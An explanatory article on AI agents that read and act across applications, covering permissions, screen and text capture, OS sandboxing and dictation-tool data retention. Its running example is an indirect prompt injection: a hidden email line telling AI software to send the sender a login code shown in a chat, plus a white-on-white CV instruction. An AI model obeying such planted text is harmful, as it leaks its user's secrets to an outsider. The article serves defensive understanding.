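# AI agents that act across all applications: permissions, screen and text capture, and sandboxing

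## Software that reads and acts in every application

A cross-application agent is AI software that can read from and act in many applications on a device. An ordinary chatbot works only with what the user types or pastes into it, and the user has to copy its answer into other programs. A cross-application agent takes text from an email or a spreadsheet, passes it to an AI model, and then acts on the result by typing, clicking or filing in whichever program the task requires. Such software runs on phones as well as desktop computers. The Scientific American article *The Her Talking Phone May Have Arrived* described a Chinese phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant runs at the operating-system level.

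Software that reads and acts in every application needs access that operating systems withhold from most programs. That access also lets it read information it wasn't meant to see and take actions nobody requested.

### Three kinds of agent

Dictation and writing tools do the least. The user speaks, or selects a passage and asks for a rewrite, and the tool puts text into the active window. According to Wispr's *Context Awareness*, Wispr Flow, a dictation app for Mac and Windows, also reads some of the text in the app where the user is dictating to help it spell names correctly.

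Other products record the screen or sound over hours or days and let the user use the record later. OpenAI's Computer History builds a timeline of what the user did on a Mac and turns it into summaries for ChatGPT (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*). Computer History works mainly from text and logged clicks, whereas Microsoft's similar Recall takes constant screenshots, as Kaspersky's *Dear diary* points out.

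Some agents carry out whole tasks. Claude can open apps, click and type on a Mac or Windows PC when it has no more direct tool for the job, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

These categories describe behaviour more than products, and one app can fit several. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a ChatGPT desktop app that can operate other apps, attach a single screenshot of the front window to a chat, and consult Computer History if the user has turned it on. Wispr Flow, a dictation tool, also has a screen-capture option. It is off by default, but the screenshots it takes can remain in the local dictation history, so someone who installed the tool for dictation may also have a limited screen recorder without thinking of it as one.

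### An invitation and a login code

Suppose a user selects an email and asks an agent to accept the invitation in it and add the date to the calendar. A chat window is open next to the mail program, and its latest message shows a temporary login code. The email also contains a line the user hasn't noticed, in which the sender instructs AI software to send him the code.

The user wants two small things done, and neither of them has anything to do with the chat window.

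### From the screen to the action

An agent first takes in part of what is on the device. This captured content can include selected text, interface text, screenshots, notifications, and sound. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, lets agents observe the screen through a screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured description of the screen, with an entry for each button or text field, that operating systems and browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. According to *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of Android agents, developers of phone agents like the tree because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable than screenshots alone. The main tests in *OS-Omni* still use only screenshots, because they are available for every application, while many applications supply a poor tree.

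A tool that takes only the selected text captures the email, including the hostile line, but not the chat that contains the login code, while a screenshot of the whole screen captures both. Filters offer limited protection here. Wispr excludes standard password fields and skips banking apps, but the code is in a chat message, and Flow can read conversation text when the user dictates in a chat.

Next the agent sends what it captured to a model, which may run on the device or on a company's servers. Dict, a Mac dictation app, can do everything locally. Birchtree Productions promises in *Buy Dict* that audio, transcripts and history stay on the machine. Dict still needs microphone access to hear the user and accessibility access to type. Computer History keeps its raw event files on the Mac, but OpenAI also processes them on its servers to write the summaries, and says that it doesn't keep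 them afterwards. So files "stored on your computer" may also be sent to a company's servers.

The model then decides what to do. In a dictation tool the decision is just a piece of finished text. For task agents, OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lays out a longer exchange:

1. A program sends the model the task.
2. The model replies with a list of proposed actions.
3. The program carries them out in order.
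4. The program takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
5. The exchange repeats until the model proposes nothing more.

In this arrangement, the model acts on the machine only through an ordinary program. That program can refuse an action or ask the user first, which makes it a natural place for safety checks. A small limitation of the design is that several actions can run between screenshots, so a window that pops up partway through won't appear in the model's input until the next screenshot.

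The agent's last step is to act. Some applications offer a structured interface, a set of named actions such as "create event", which an agent can use without looking at the screen. Otherwise the agent uses synthetic input, meaning keystrokes, clicks or text that software produces and delivers to an application as if the user had made them. Claude tries a connector (Anthropic's name for a link to a service such as Gmail or Slack) first, then the browser, then the screen. Anthropic notes that reading Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while working through the Slack window is much slower and more error-prone. In the invitation case, an agent with connectors for mail and calendar might not need to see the chat window.

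Dictation tools perform these steps once per utterance, though Flow has an optional feature that monitors the text box after pasting to learn from the user's corrections. Recorders capture and summarise all day, and any action comes later. A task agent may repeat the steps many times for one request, and each new screenshot could contain something that misleads it.

### What operating systems keep apart

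Operating systems normally keep applications apart, so that a game can't read the user's mail. This is isolation. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper from 1975, defined complete isolation as a system of compartments between which no information or control can flow. No personal computer goes that far. People copy from one window into another, and programs open each other's files. But the separation is strict enough that a cross-application agent can't do its job without exceptions to it. Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, quotes the writer John Gruber on why the ChatGPT and Claude apps are missing from Apple's Mac App Store: they do too much outside the sandbox that the store requires. (A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, programs, accounts and networks a program can reach.)

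The exceptions are permissions, which are the operating system's recorded decisions to let a program use a protected resource or function. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs two of them on a Mac before it can operate other apps. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Screen Recording lets Codex see the target app, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. Codex then asks for the user's approval before using each app. OpenAI's software enforces these approvals itself, while macOS enforces the two permissions.

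Agents need broad permissions because they have to interpret whatever application is running and send it commands. *HIDAgent* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building agents, compares them with the screen readers that blind people use, which require significant access for the same reason. The comparison is fair, but unlike a screen reader, an agent can follow instructions contained in the text it reads.

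Saltzer and Schroeder also introduced the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the access its present task needs. One reason they gave was that this limits the damage from accidents. To handle the invitation, the agent needs to read one email, send one reply and add one calendar entry. Permission to record the screen and control other apps goes far beyond that, and it lasts after the calendar entry is made. Agents hold such broad standing access because their makers can't know in advance what users will ask for. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adopts least privilege as a design rule, with agents that start with limited permissions and work in a separate "agent workspace".

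The 1975 glossary also uses the term "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. Permission to see the screen doesn't provide confinement, so once the agent has read the login code, what happens to the code depends on the agent.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Around 1977, engineers at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write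 there and let it overwrite the file.

Nobody broke in, and every component followed its rules. The user wasn't allowed to access the billing file, but he got the compiler, which had permission, to do it for him. A confused deputy is a program like this, tricked into using its own legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters" and couldn't keep their authority separate. The engineers tried patching the rules, but each new clause opened a hole somewhere or broke a working program, and the test for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators.

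The email's sender is in the same position as the compiler's user. He can't see the chat window, but the agent can, and if it obeys the instruction in his email, it uses its own user's access to serve him. The agent is in one respect more vulnerable than the compiler, because the compiler could tell a file name from a command. No choice of file name could have made the compiler do a different job.

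Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that names one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have held a ticket for the statistics file. The user would have had to supply his own ticket for the debugging output, and he had none for the billing file. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security firm Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents. In the invitation example, the agent would have a ticket for that email and another for adding a calendar entry, but none for the chat. Capabilities suit agents that work through structured interfaces, but it is much harder to see how they would work for an agent that reads the screen, because it takes in everything visible at once.

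### Indirect prompt injection

The hostile line in the email is an indirect prompt injection. This is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, which the model then follows as if they came from the user. Microsoft calls this cross-prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described the attack when most work on manipulating language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Once an application feeds the model web pages or emails, an outsider can write part of the model's input without using the application. The paper demonstrated the attack on real systems, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing.

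*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the underlying problem using a trusted prompt and untrusted data. When an employer asks a model to assess a job applicant, the request is the prompt and the CV is the data. The applicant can add a sentence to the CV telling the model to recommend him, printed in white on white so that no human reader notices. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Generative AI Models* (2024), also warns of characters that software processes but readers never see. Reading an email before giving it to the agent is therefore a weak safeguard.

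Cross-application agents make this harder because much of what they read comes from other people. *Not an A11y* lists notifications, web pages, calendar entries, notes and contacts among the places where such text can appear on a phone. It treats the whole accessibility tree as untrusted and asks whether an agent can separate the user's intent from the surrounding content when both reach it as natural language. So far, agents can't do this reliably. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, says that in some circumstances Claude follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions, although Anthropic has trained it to resist such commands.

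### Four sources of harm

Hostile text is only one possible cause of harm, and a defence against it may not protect against the others, so it helps to identify where the harm comes from.

An instruction to the agent may come from whoever wrote the content on the screen. If the agent reads mail, the sender of an invitation needs only an email address to give it instructions, not an account on the user's computer or a flaw in its operating system.

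Other programs on the device may gain access to the sensitive material an agent gathers in one place, even if they could never have collected it themselves. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI warns that the summaries Computer History writes are unencrypted, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them. The summaries also stay on the disk until the user deletes them. A login code in a recorded chat would soon expire, but the rest of the chat might still be sensitive. Software can also tamper with the agent directly. A security researcher found that another local program could redirect dictation traffic from Meta's Muse.

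The company that receives the data can do harm even if every program works as intended and nobody attacks anything. If the agent sends a screenshot to a cloud model, it also sends any message visible in a chat window, and the person who wrote that message never agreed to this. Fortune (2026) reported that the privacy company Proton had criticised a ChatGPT plugin for Apple's Messages because it can reach the messages of people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads Messages only when a request calls for it, and that the desktop app stores conversations locally by default. This limits how much the company receives but doesn't give the other people in the conversation any say. A model that runs entirely on the device would remove this problem, but it wouldn't protect the agent from hostile emails.

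The agent can also make mistakes. It might read 4/3 as 3 April when the sender meant 4 March, or accept the wrong invitation. Anthropic says that Claude makes mistakes and that no sandbox or similar barrier separates it from the user's applications when it works through the screen. Errors can also spread from one program to another. For example, a link that Claude clicks in a mail app may open in Chrome even if the user never let Claude use Chrome. OpenAI warns that websites may treat an agent's actions in a signed-in browser as the user's own, and an organiser who receives a mistaken acceptance will assume the user sent it.

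## How the software reads the screen and types into other programs

How the agent reads the screen determines whether it receives the login code in the chat window. It can read the user's current selection, the clipboard, the text that applications supply for screen readers, a screenshot, or notifications from other apps. Many products combine several of these. Google's Gemini app for the Mac is both a dictation tool and a task agent. It types dictated text into any program, as Wispr Flow and its competitor Willow do, and Digital Trends reported that this feature is on by default. On 19 November 2026 Google added computer use, which *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) describes as a way to automate repetitive tasks across apps and websites.

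### The selection and the clipboard

The selection is the text the user has highlighted. An agent can request it directly from the application. Some tools instead simulate the copy shortcut and read the result from the clipboard, which also works in programs that don't make the selection available to other software.

In principle, this channel returns exactly what the user chose, but tools often add to it. In Gemini's Speak to Window mode, the user holds down a key and talks. According to Google's *Use the Gemini app on Mac*, the app then sends Gemini the highlighted content and context from the highlighted window. Someone who highlights only the date in the invitation may therefore send other parts of the email, perhaps including the hostile line.

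The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, from any application, often in several formats at once (plain text, formatted text, an image). That content may be unrelated to the current task. If the user copied a password ten minutes ago and hasn't copied anything since, a program that reads the clipboard may well get the password. On Windows, an ordinary desktop program can read the clipboard without any sign on the screen.

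Phones restrict clipboard access more strictly. iOS prompts the user for permission before an app may paste something from another app, according to a 2026 post on Apple's developer forum. The prompt doesn't appear if the user taps the system's paste button, since the tap already shows that the user wants to paste. Android 10 and later let only the app in use and the default keyboard app read the clipboard. Android 12 and later also show a short message when an app reads something that another app put there.

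### The accessibility interface

The accessibility interface is the part of the operating system that supplies the accessibility tree and lets one program operate another. Each entry in the tree gives an element's type (such as a button, text field, or list), label, current value, position on the screen, and the actions it accepts, such as "press". A blind user's screen reader requests these entries and speaks them aloud, while an agent requests them and puts them into the model's input as text.

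For the mail window, the tree would contain the message, the buttons for replying and accepting, and usually the list of other messages beside it, with senders and subject lines. It can also include things that aren't visible, such as the end of an email the user hasn't scrolled to, or a window that another window covers. In Google's *Gemini for macOS*, Gemini works with what is visible in a window the user shares, but to let it read full pages in the browser, the user has to turn on Accessibility for it in the Mac's settings.

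Apple's *Mac User Guide* warns that an app with this access can also reach the user's contacts, calendar and other information. It advises granting access only to apps the user knows and trusts. Narrower access would be hard to offer because a screen reader that needed approval for every window would be unusable.

Password fields are the main exception. Applications normally label them as such in the tree and leave out what the user has typed. A login code in a chat message remains readable because the chat program handles it like any other message.

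Nothing on the screen changes when a program reads the tree. In *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control*, Cross (2026) reports that a test version of macOS from November 2026 added an indicator that shows when one app is actively controlling another. This should help users notice an agent at work, but an agent can read a great deal before it controls anything, and it isn't clear that reading alone would trigger the indicator.

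### Screenshots and notifications

A screenshot contains only pixels, so a vision model (an AI model that accepts images as input) has to find the text and buttons and work out where to click. Google's developer guide to computer use describes the same exchange of screenshots and actions as OpenAI's. Screenshots work even for games, drawing programs and remote-desktop windows that have almost nothing in their accessibility trees.

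A screenshot of the whole display also gives the agent the chat window, the names of open browser tabs and any visible notifications. Some products crop the picture. OpenWork, a company whose agent operates Mac apps, says in its documentation that the agent captures only the selected app's window. In the invitation task, that would keep the chat out of the screenshot but still include the subject lines of the user's other emails, since they are in the same window.

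Operating systems don't always show the user that a program is capturing the screen. macOS can show an icon while a program records. Windows 11 draws a coloured border around a window if the program uses Microsoft's newer capture functions, but older functions still work and draw nothing. A single screenshot takes a fraction of a second, so the user may miss an indicator even where there is one. Some agent makers provide their own view. OpenWork's software shows the window the agent is using and the agent's activity, with buttons to take over or stop. Cross reports that Gemini works in a background window with a live preview. These views help users catch mistakes, but they come from the agent's own software, not the operating system.

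Some systems, mainly Android, let an app read other apps' notifications directly. Once the user has approved it, an Android app can receive each notification with the name of the app that posted it, a title (often the sender's name) and some or all of the message. Smartwatch apps depend on this access. An agent that only handles calendar invitations needs almost none of the information. The user gets no sign that a second app has read a notification. Notifications often contain login codes, and since version 15 Android has removed the codes it detects before passing notifications to most such apps. macOS has no comparable public interface, so an agent there would typically read the notification banner through the accessibility tree or a screenshot.

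### The invitation, channel by channel

Suppose the mail and chat windows are side by side, and the user's calendar program is open behind them. The table shows what an agent would capture through each channel alone.

| Channel | The email | The calendar | The login code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | The highlighted passage, with the hostile line if it falls inside | Nothing | Nothing |
| Selection with window context | The passage and some or all of the message around it | Nothing | Nothing |
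| Clipboard | Nothing, unless the user copied it | Nothing, unless the user copied it | Only if the user copied the code |
| Interface text of the mail window | The whole message, including parts below the edge of the window, and probably other subject lines | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also appears in an email |
| Interface text of all applications | The same | The entries the calendar has loaded, although other windows cover them | The code |
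| Screenshot of the mail window | The visible part of the message and other visible subject lines | Nothing | Nothing, unless it also appears in an email |
| Screenshot of the whole screen | The same | Nothing, while other windows cover it | The code |
| Notifications | A preview, if the email has just arrived | Reminders that come up during the task | The code, if the chat app includes it in a notification and the system doesn't remove it |

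How much the agent reads matters more here than whether it uses interface text or screenshots. With either technique, it captures the code from the chat if it reads the whole desktop, but not if it reads only the mail window. The mail window won't show whether the user is already busy that day, though, so to finish the task the agent also has to open the calendar or use a structured interface to it.

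Cross reports that Google, in its documentation for computer use on the Mac, warns users that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes, including codes visible in desktop or messaging apps. A service sends these short codes by a separate route to confirm the user's identity, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in. That protection is weaker if one program can both fill in the login page and read the code. Users can choose which apps Gemini may work in, and Cross recommends granting access only to those the task requires, which in the invitation case would leave out the chat app.

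### Writing into another program

After reading the invitation, the agent has to enter text in the reply and click a button. If it has no structured interface for this, it can use an accessibility action, synthetic key and pointer events, or the clipboard.

An accessibility action targets one element in the tree. For example, the agent's software sends the mail program a request to press its "Accept" button or set the text of the reply field. The pointer doesn't need to move, and the window often doesn't have to be in front. The action is precise, but the user can easily miss it, since the agent can press a button in a covered window and only the result will be visible. Accessibility actions also depend on the application describing its elements properly. If a button has no entry in the tree, or its entry accepts no actions, the agent has to click it some other way.

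Synthetic input instead follows the same path as real input. When a person presses a key, the keyboard driver passes the event to the part of the operating system that manages windows, which delivers it to the active window. On Windows, a function called SendInput adds artificial events at the start of this path. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) calls the function a backdoor into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use. SendInput has no information about which window will receive the events.

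The 2010 post answers a reader who wanted several applications to have keyboard focus at once, each with a different person typing into it. The reader had tried posting input messages directly to the applications, but that hadn't worked. An agent faces the same limit because a normal desktop session has only one active window. An agent that types with synthetic keystrokes therefore shares the keyboard with the user, and if both type at once, their letters can mix.

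Synthetic input can do whatever the user's keyboard and mouse can do in the programs it can reach. For example, a line break in a dictated reply can act as the Enter key, which sends the message in many chat programs. The user can watch the letters appear and the pointer move, unless this happens too quickly.

The software can paste text instead of typing it letter by letter. It puts the finished text on the clipboard, simulates the paste shortcut, and often restores whatever was on the clipboard before. Pasting is fast and handles long passages and unusual characters well. However, it briefly replaces the contents of the user's clipboard, usually without the user seeing this happen, and a clipboard manager (a program that keeps a history of copied items) may store the agent's text. If the software restores the old contents before the receiving program has read the new ones, the old contents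 go into the document. A login code the user copied earlier could then end up in a reply to an invitation.

The receiving application usually can't tell an agent's input from a person's, because a synthetic key press or paste arrives like any other. Windows marks artificial events, but a program has to install a low-level hook to see the mark, and ordinary programs don't. Accessibility actions look a little different because they arrive through the accessibility interface, but an AI agent's request looks much like a screen reader's. Applications have a strong reason not to try to sort human input from artificial input on their own, since refusing all artificial input would shut out on-screen keyboards, voice control and other aids that disabled people depend on.

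### When the active window changes

A model takes seconds to answer, and users may switch windows while they wait. Suppose a user asks for a short reply to an invitation, then clicks on a chat window to read a new message. When the reply is ready, the software types it into the active window, which is now the chat. If the text contains a line break, the chat program may send it.

Speak to Window is designed to act in whichever window is active when Gemini's response is ready. Google explains that a user can select content in one window, start speaking, and then switch to another. This is convenient for moving meeting notes into an email, but it puts text in the wrong place if the user switched windows for another reason. Google also advises users to deselect highlighted material after starting, so that Gemini doesn't replace it. A user who highlights an invitation only to show Gemini what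 to reply to might lose text this way if the highlighted passage is editable, for example in a draft.

Speak to Window also has a reasoning setting, which makes Gemini try to recognise whether the user's words are an instruction or something to write down. Someone dictating "move the meeting to Thursday" in an email would want the sentence written, not carried out in the calendar. With the setting off, Gemini writes what the user says and cleans up the pauses, which avoids this confusion but makes the tool less capable.

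Delays in the operating system add to the problem. Microsoft's *Starting on the other side of this airtight hatchway* discusses a complaint about a script that generated random key presses for several minutes. The computer stayed sluggish for minutes after the script had stopped, because the system was still working through the queued events. A sensible agent wouldn't produce input at that rate, but the example shows that stopping a program doesn't necessarily cancel the input it has already sent, which matters for any "stop" button on an agent.

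Clicks can also hit the wrong target. If the model locates an "Accept" button in a screenshot and a dialog box opens there before the click arrives, the click lands on the dialog. The agent's software can check which window is active just before it acts, which prevents most accidents, though the window can still change between the check and the click. An accessibility action is safer because it specifies the element rather than a place on the screen, but the element's contents may have changed, for instance if a new email has arrived and moved the others down the list.

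A separate workspace addresses the cause more directly. Gemini's background window, as Cross describes it, should let the agent work without taking the keyboard from the user. Microsoft's agent workspace on Windows also keeps the agent's work apart from the user's. Dictation tools can't use a separate workspace because they're meant to write where the user is working.

### What the operating systems block

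Besides the permissions that users grant, each platform has its own technical barriers. These predate AI agents and protect against different things, so an agent may face a firm barrier on one system and none on another.

#### macOS

macOS protects the typing of passwords. When an application turns on secure keyboard entry, other programs can't read the keys the user presses. Krypted's *Secure Keyboard Entry on macOS* traces the feature to Mac OS X 10.3, which came out in 2003, and explains that it closed off the functions people had used to write keystroke loggers. Apple's standard password fields turn it on by themselves. Applications that draw their own fields have to do it in their own code, and they haven't always done so. In 2005 a user reported to Mozilla that Firefox's password fields left the mode off, so that the keys a user pressed showed up in another program. Mozilla has since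 closed the report.

Secure entry affects the whole system while it is on. JetBrains' developer documentation page *setSecureKeyboardEntryEnabled* tells programmers to enable it only when they need it and to disable it afterwards. According to the Mac developer blog Bitsplitting, an Apple technical note likewise asks developers to use secure input "fairly". A report on the 1Password Community forum (2026) describes the password manager keeping the mode on after the user had switched to another app, which broke keyboard shortcuts and text-expansion tools across the Mac. An agent that the user starts with a keyboard shortcut could stop responding for the same reason.

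The protection covers keys only as the user presses them. It wouldn't hide text already on the screen, such as the login code in the chat, from a screenshot or the accessibility tree. macOS controls access to both through permissions that the user grants in its settings.

#### Windows

Windows gives every process, or running program, an integrity level that reflects how much power it has. Most programs the user starts run at medium, and a program the user has approved to run as administrator runs at high. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for security flaws, explains that a medium process can't send messages to the windows of a high one, apart from a small set that Windows permits. According to Microsoft, a program can likewise inject synthetic input only into applications at an equal or lower level. When this rule blocks an agent's keystrokes, the function that sends them fails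 without giving the reason, so the software can't easily explain to the user why nothing happened.

This barrier wouldn't protect the login code, because the mail program, chat, calendar and agent would all normally run at the medium level, and Windows lets programs at the same level read and operate one another. The levels also restrict writing more than reading. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* says the default policy limits write access by lower-level processes. An agent that can't type into an administrator's window can usually still capture a picture of it.

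Screen readers need to work in administrators' windows too, so Windows makes an exception for them, called UI Access. To get it, a program must carry a digital signature and sit in a protected folder. Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) explains that the conditions are strict because the exception bypasses the barrier. Microsoft also tells developers to use it only for assistive technology, which rules out most AI agents, though an agent built for disabled users might have a fair claim to it. Google Project Zero found nine ways around a new Windows protection for administrator rights and traced five of them to UI Access. Microsoft has fixed all nine.

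Windows restricts access to a few parts of the system more tightly. Microsoft says it keeps other processes from communicating with one system dialog so that malicious software can't simulate the user's input there, and that other processes can't normally reach the logon screen. Prompts that ask the user to approve something need this protection, because if an agent could click "Yes" in them, the approval wouldn't show that the user had agreed.

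#### Android

By default, an ordinary Android app can't read another app's window or send touches to it. Only software signed by the device maker can get the permission to inject input events into other apps, so a store app can't get it by asking the user. A store app can operate other apps only as an accessibility service, which the user has to enable in the settings. It can then read their interface text, press their buttons and perform gestures.

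Software needs the user's consent, given through a system dialog, to record the screen. Since version 14, Android has required new consent for each recording session, and it lets the user share a single app instead of the whole screen. Applications can mark their windows as secure, which keeps them out of screenshots. On Android, sharing only the mail app would keep the chat out of the recording, although an accessibility service could still read it.

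Google restricts its own agent more than these rules require. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a test feature that operates selected apps for jobs such as booking rides and ordering food. The feature runs only on the Pixel 10 series and Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, for adults in the United States or Korea. Google's product decisions limit which apps the agent can operate, in addition to the limits Android enforces.

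#### Linux

Linux has two very different systems for managing windows. The older one, X11, dates from the 1980s and generally trusts every program that connects to it. Any connected program, including an agent, can capture the contents of other windows (such as a login code), read the user's keystrokes and send artificial ones, all without a permission prompt.

Wayland, which has replaced X11 on most major desktops, gives each program access only to its own window and the input meant for it. A program that needs more access has to go through a portal, a service that shows the user a dialog and then passes on what the user has approved. One portal provides screenshots, another provides live video of a screen or window, and a third lets a program send keyboard and pointer input. If the user shares only the mail window, the program can't see other windows, such as a chat. Desktops can remember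 the choice, so the dialog may not appear every time.

Linux programs, however, exchange accessibility information over a separate channel, outside Wayland. A program that isn't in a sandbox can generally read interface text there without going through a portal. Wayland's stricter limits on screenshots therefore don't protect on-screen words that an application also supplies as text.

### Interface text compared with screenshots

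Interface text usually takes less computation for a model to process than a screenshot. The computation for a screenshot depends mainly on the size of the image, however much the window contains, while the computation for interface text grows with the number of elements. A complicated web page can produce thousands of entries, and the software then has to leave some out before it sends the rest to the model. If it leaves out the wrong ones, the agent may fail to find a button that is visible on the screen.

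The accessibility tree and screenshots each leave things out. Text from the tree is exact, so the agent won't mistake a 1 for a 7 in a date, and it can read to the end of a long email without scrolling. But each application's developers have to supply the labels and descriptions. If they don't, a button may appear in the tree as just "button", and a photograph may have no description. A screenshot shows what the user would see, including layout, colours and pictures, but the model can misread small text, and the screenshot omits anything below the edge of the window.

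Interface text can include content the user hasn't seen, which is both useful and risky. The part of an email that the user hasn't scrolled to might contain the address of the meeting, but it might also contain an attacker's instructions in white text on a white background, which the tree can return like any other text. Such text is hard or impossible to see in a screenshot, so a screenshot keeps the agent's input closer to what the user saw. Screenshots can still contain hostile content, because an attacker can write instructions in plain view.

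Screenshots and interface text pose different privacy risks. Screenshots can capture photographs, faces and other people's messages, while interface text can include the contents of covered windows and parts of documents the user never viewed. Interface text is easier to filter because the accessibility tree labels each element, so the software can keep the text of an email and drop everything else before anything leaves the computer. To remove a login code from a screenshot, the software first has to recognise the code in the image.

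Screen capture permission alone lets a program see the screen but not click anything, while the accessibility interface generally provides both reading and control. A tool that only summarises what is on the screen would therefore have less power if it used screenshots, even though it might collect more information. To answer the invitation, the agent needs to act anyway, so it should probably read only the text of the mail window and take a screenshot of that window if the text is incomplete. Capturing the full screen would add the chat and its login code without helping with the reply.

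## Continuous listening and stored screen histories

A single screenshot contains a login code only if the window showing it is open at the time. Software that captures the screen all day will almost certainly capture a code eventually, and may keep it for months. Similarly, a tool that turns on the microphone for ten seconds while the user holds a key picks up much less than one that leaves it on through every meeting.

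### On request, on a trigger, or all the time

Capture on request starts when the user does something specific, such as holding down a key to dictate or attaching a screenshot to a question. The user knows when it starts and can close the chat window first.

Triggered capture starts when the software detects an event, such as the start of a video call or a wake word (a phrase like "Hey Siri" that activates a voice assistant). To detect a wake word, the software has to keep the microphone on continuously. Usually a small detector on the device checks the last few seconds of sound, discards them if nothing matches, and passes on only what follows a match. The more often the detector mistakes other sounds for the wake word, the less private this is.

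Continuous capture, which Recall and Computer History both use, runs until someone turns it off. One screenshot every five seconds adds up to 5,760 over an eight-hour day. If a login code stays on the screen for ten minutes, 120 of those images contain it. If the user searches the record twice that day, for a web page and a figure from a spreadsheet, nearly all the images are irrelevant to both searches. A recorder can skip images that barely differ from the last one, but this saves disk space more than it protects anyone, since the skipped images held almost nothing new.

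A longer record also gives an attacker more to steal. Malware can usually watch the screen from the day it arrives, but on a computer with a recorder it may also get the months before that. The login code will have expired by then, but a medical letter or a private conversation will still be sensitive. If the recorder captures the hostile instruction in the invitation email, a model may also read it weeks later, when the user asks for a summary of the month.

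A tool that records only on request may still have parts that run all the time. *How Wispr Flow Ate My Spacebar* (2026), an unnamed software engineer's analysis of Wispr Flow's log files on one Mac, describes an example. Flow transcribes only on request, but over about 30 hours it logged which app or website was in front 1,688 times, including 22 entries for Gmail. These entries were on the Mac and don't prove that Wispr received them. Flow also has to monitor the keyboard constantly to detect its own shortcut. On 4 April 2026 it wrongly registered the Option key as held down, treated each press of the space bar as the shortcut, and discarded 145 spaces in under ten minutes.

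### From the microphone to the text

A dictation tool first runs speech detection on microphone audio to separate speech from silence and background noise and to find where each utterance begins and ends. This step doesn't identify the speaker. A second model, on the device or on a server, then transcribes the speech.

Some tools send text from the screen along with the audio. In one dictation the engineer traced, Flow spent 336 milliseconds collecting text from the active window, had a language model pick out five proper nouns, and sent several updates to the transcription server while the user was speaking. The transcription took about 200 milliseconds.

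A language model then cleans up the transcript by removing hesitations, adding punctuation and adjusting the tone. For example, "Thursday, no, sorry, Friday" becomes "Friday". At this step, the tool can change the user's meaning, for instance by dropping a "not" or by answering a dictated question instead of writing it down. After that, the tool types or pastes the text.

Retention is the step users see least. One utterance can leave behind the audio, the raw transcript, the cleaned-up version and the user's later corrections, and there may be copies on the device, on the company's servers and with a supplier that runs the model. Flow's database on the engineer's Mac had fields for all four, and for the contents of the text box, text from the screen and a screenshot, although the version the engineer examined didn't appear to save a screenshot every time.

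### What dictation tools send and keep

Wispr transcribes all dictation on servers, which it says is the best way to make transcription fast and accurate. According to Wispr's *Data Controls*, a page from August 2026, Flow always uses the name of the app and the text surrounding the dictation in the same text box. If the user has turned on Context Awareness, Flow may also use text from the rest of the active window. A Wispr policy from May 2024 already described Flow as gathering what was on the screen and sending it to Wispr's servers with the audio.

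Wispr's *Security and privacy overview*, updated on 4 December 2026, says that a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls both whether Wispr may train its models on a user's dictation and whether the text and audio stay on its servers. The setting is on by default for Free and Pro accounts, though new users see the choice during setup, and off for Enterprise accounts. If the user turns it off, the servers store only metadata, such as when each dictation happened, how long it lasted and which program or site received the text. The history on the user's own computer remains either way.

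Another setting, Dictation Cloud Storage, sounds as if it does the same job, but according to the December page, it doesn't currently change what Wispr stores. In August, Wispr had written that it controls whether transcripts and audio stay on Wispr's servers. A Pro user who turned off only this setting could reasonably believe that Wispr wasn't keeping their recordings, when it probably was.

The engineer's findings mostly match Wispr's account. With data sharing off, Flow still uploaded metadata, in one case 5,222 bytes about eight dictations, and Wispr now says it keeps such data. The engineer didn't intercept network traffic, and instead inferred the contents of the updates Flow sent during dictation from the order of the log entries. That inference is plausible, given what Wispr says about Context Awareness.

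The engineer's criticism goes too far in places. Wispr's *Privacy Policy* describes the screen text as "limited, relevant content", and the engineer objects that Flow read up to 214 elements of a web page. A complicated page can have thousands, so 214 may well be a limit. The engineer also claims that Wispr discloses none of this, despite quoting its description of Context Awareness. The most worrying finding is probably the 694-megabyte local database, which held 3,404 dictations, with 198 megabytes of audio. Since the engineer could open it, other programs running under the same account probably could too.

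Typeless, another dictation app, has attracted similar criticism. *Japanese engineer warns Typeless poses serious privacy risks* (Rocky, 2026) summarises an analysis of version 0.9.3 for the Mac by an engineer who posts as @medmuspg. The engineer found no speech model in the app, which sends compressed audio to Amazon's cloud servers. The app could also read full web addresses, window titles, text on the screen and the clipboard, and monitor the keyboard. The engineer didn't accuse the company of misusing this access. A database on the Mac held transcripts and web addresses in plain text, and the app didn't fully delete audio files. Rocky sees this as conflicting with the company's promise of "zero data retention", though the promise could still be true if it covers only the servers.

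Raycast, which makes a launcher app with a dictation feature, sends audio to the speech company ElevenLabs and saves the transcripts on the user's device. Under their agreement, ElevenLabs keeps neither the audio nor the transcript. Dict can work locally, so it doesn't have to send anything.

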